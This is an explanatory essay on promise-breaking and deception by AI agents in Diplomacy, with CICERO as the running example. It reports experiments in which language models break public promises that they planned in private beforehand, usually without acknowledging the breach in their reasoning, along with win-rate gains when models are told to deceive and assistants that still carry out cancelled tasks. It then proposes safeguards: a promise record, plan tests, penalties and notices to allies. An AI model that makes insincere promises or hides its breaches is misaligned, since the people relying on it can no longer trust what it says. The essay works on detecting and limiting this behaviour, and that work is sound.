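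The study also gives a rough idea of how much honesty reduces a player's chance of winning. When O'Neill and colleagues told the mixed group's models to deceive opponents where necessary, the models' win rate rose from 22.2% to 32.7%. Telling them to bargain harder raised it to 30.9%, as did telling them to seek more support. An honest player may therefore be able to make up much of the disadvantage by negotiating better, although neither of these last two instructions ruled out deception.

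In another experiment, reported in *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models write a private plan, announce an action publicly and then choose what to do. A promise was insincere from the start if the plan already contradicted the announcement, whereas the model changed course later if only the final action contradicted it. CICERO's published game records do not show this difference.

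The results depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none of its announcements in one game and 61.9% in another, while Llama-4-Maverick ranged from 10.2% to 98.6%. In the games with the most broken announcements, more than 90% of the breaks were already in the private plan. But when GPT-5.2 had to decide whether to volunteer for a task that would put it at a disadvantage, only 4.5% of its breaks were in its private plan.

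A similar log of CICERO's intents could show whether its promise to defend England in the North Sea was sincere. The log would be better evidence than these written plans, which may not reflect how a language model reaches a decision.

Language models may also break a promise without mentioning it. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), nine models broke public promises in 56.6% of scenarios, and most of the models usually did so without acknowledging the breach in their reasoning. The researchers assigned these promises, so the models might treat their own differently. Still, the result is a reason to include earlier promises directly in the input to whatever system chooses the next action.

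### Four checks for CICERO's pipeline

A builder could add four checks to CICERO. Nobody has tested any of them in CICERO, but there is some evidence from other settings.

| Check | What researchers have tested | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Record of promises | Records kept by chat assistants at work | Processing time and wrong entries |
| Test of each new plan | Formal agreements in Diplomacy | Some strong moves become unavailable |
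| Price for breaking a promise | Punishment and payments between players, but no price inside the planner | A lower score against players who break promises |
| Notice to the ally | Chat assistants reporting a cancelled task, but no warnings between rivals | The ally can prepare for an attack |

CICERO could keep a record of its promises by running Meta's intent model on each message it sent and storing the promised orders, the recipient and the turn. The model was 97% accurate in Meta's test. At that rate, it would get about four of CICERO's 128 messages per game wrong. The actual number would probably be higher because many messages are vaguer than those in the test. A promise to keep Galicia empty would need a different kind of entry, such as a list of forbidden moves that applies for several turns.

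CICERO would also need to know when a promise no longer applies. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this with AI assistants in a simulated workplace chat in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*. An assistant promised to do something later, such as book a room, and then someone cancelled the request. Without instructions about who could cancel, Qwen3.5-9B still carried out the task in 67% of runs where the requester, or someone the requester had named, cancelled it. Letting the assistants keep their own record of promises stopped this error in four of five models.

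GPT-6 Luna handled 49% of cases correctly when given a short set of rules that let only the person who had made a request, or someone they had named, cancel it. Adding the record raised this to 83%. In Diplomacy, the same rule would let Italy, but not Turkey, release Austria from a promise of support that Italy had requested.

The *test* would compare each new plan with the record, and it should also run before CICERO sends a new promise. In game 438141, the record would have contained France's agreement with Germany to attack the North Sea, so the test could have blocked France's promise to England to defend it. DeepMind's agents applied a similar test by removing actions that broke an agreement. If none of the 35 actions on its shortlist kept every promise, CICERO's planner might have to search for more, which would take time.

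Promises with conditions are harder to test. In *GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), pairs of cooperating agents in Minecraft wrote their commitments in a form that software could check. One agent's duty began only after the software confirmed that the other had delivered its materials. Diplomacy players submit their orders at the same time, so CICERO could not check whether another player had kept its side of a deal before submitting its own orders.

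A *price* would let CICERO break a promise when a great deal was at stake. The planner would choose the action with the highest value of

u(a) + λ log τ(a) − c × B(a)

The first two terms are CICERO's existing rule. B(a) is the number of promises in the record that action a would break, and c is the penalty for breaking one. In the earlier example, CICERO would betray Italy for any gain above 0.011. Setting c to 0.05 would raise this threshold to 0.061, more than the 0.055 that a sixth supply center was worth to a player with five. CICERO would then keep its promise even if betrayal were certain to win that center.

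A penalty for breaking promises can work when players really have to pay it. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compared several ways to get language models to cooperate in simple games that reward selfish play. Contracts with payments between players and letting a neutral mediator choose the moves were among the most effective. Repeated play worked much less well when partners kept changing. But Diplomacy has no payments, so CICERO's penalty would exist only in its own planner, where other players couldn't see it or rely on it. Unlike the fear of retaliation, though, it would still apply on the last turn.

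A penalty for breaking promises could make CICERO lose more games. DeepMind's agents that always kept their agreements did badly against Conditional Deviators unless enough players punished betrayal. CICERO would probably be at less of a disadvantage than those agents, because it could still break a promise for a large enough gain.

A *notice* would tell the ally when CICERO's plan no longer matched its promise. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the rules required assistants to inform anyone whose request had been cancelled by someone else on their behalf. GPT-6.1 Sol never did this without the rules and did it 88% of the time with them, but Qwen3.5-9B improved only from 4% to 16%. A builder should therefore not rely on CICERO's dialogue model to send the notice. Instead, code could send a fixed message whenever the test found a broken promise. That message would have to bypass the value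 filter, which might otherwise remove it.

The notice could withdraw the promise without revealing the whole plan. For example, CICERO could write "Don't count on my support in Bulgaria this turn" and leave out its attack on Venice. Italy might still guess what was coming and guard Venice, so this check could hurt CICERO's play more than the others. The check would also need a deadline, because Italy would have no time to react if CICERO changed its plan in the last few seconds. For perhaps the last 30 seconds of each turn, the planner would have to reject any new plan that broke a promise.
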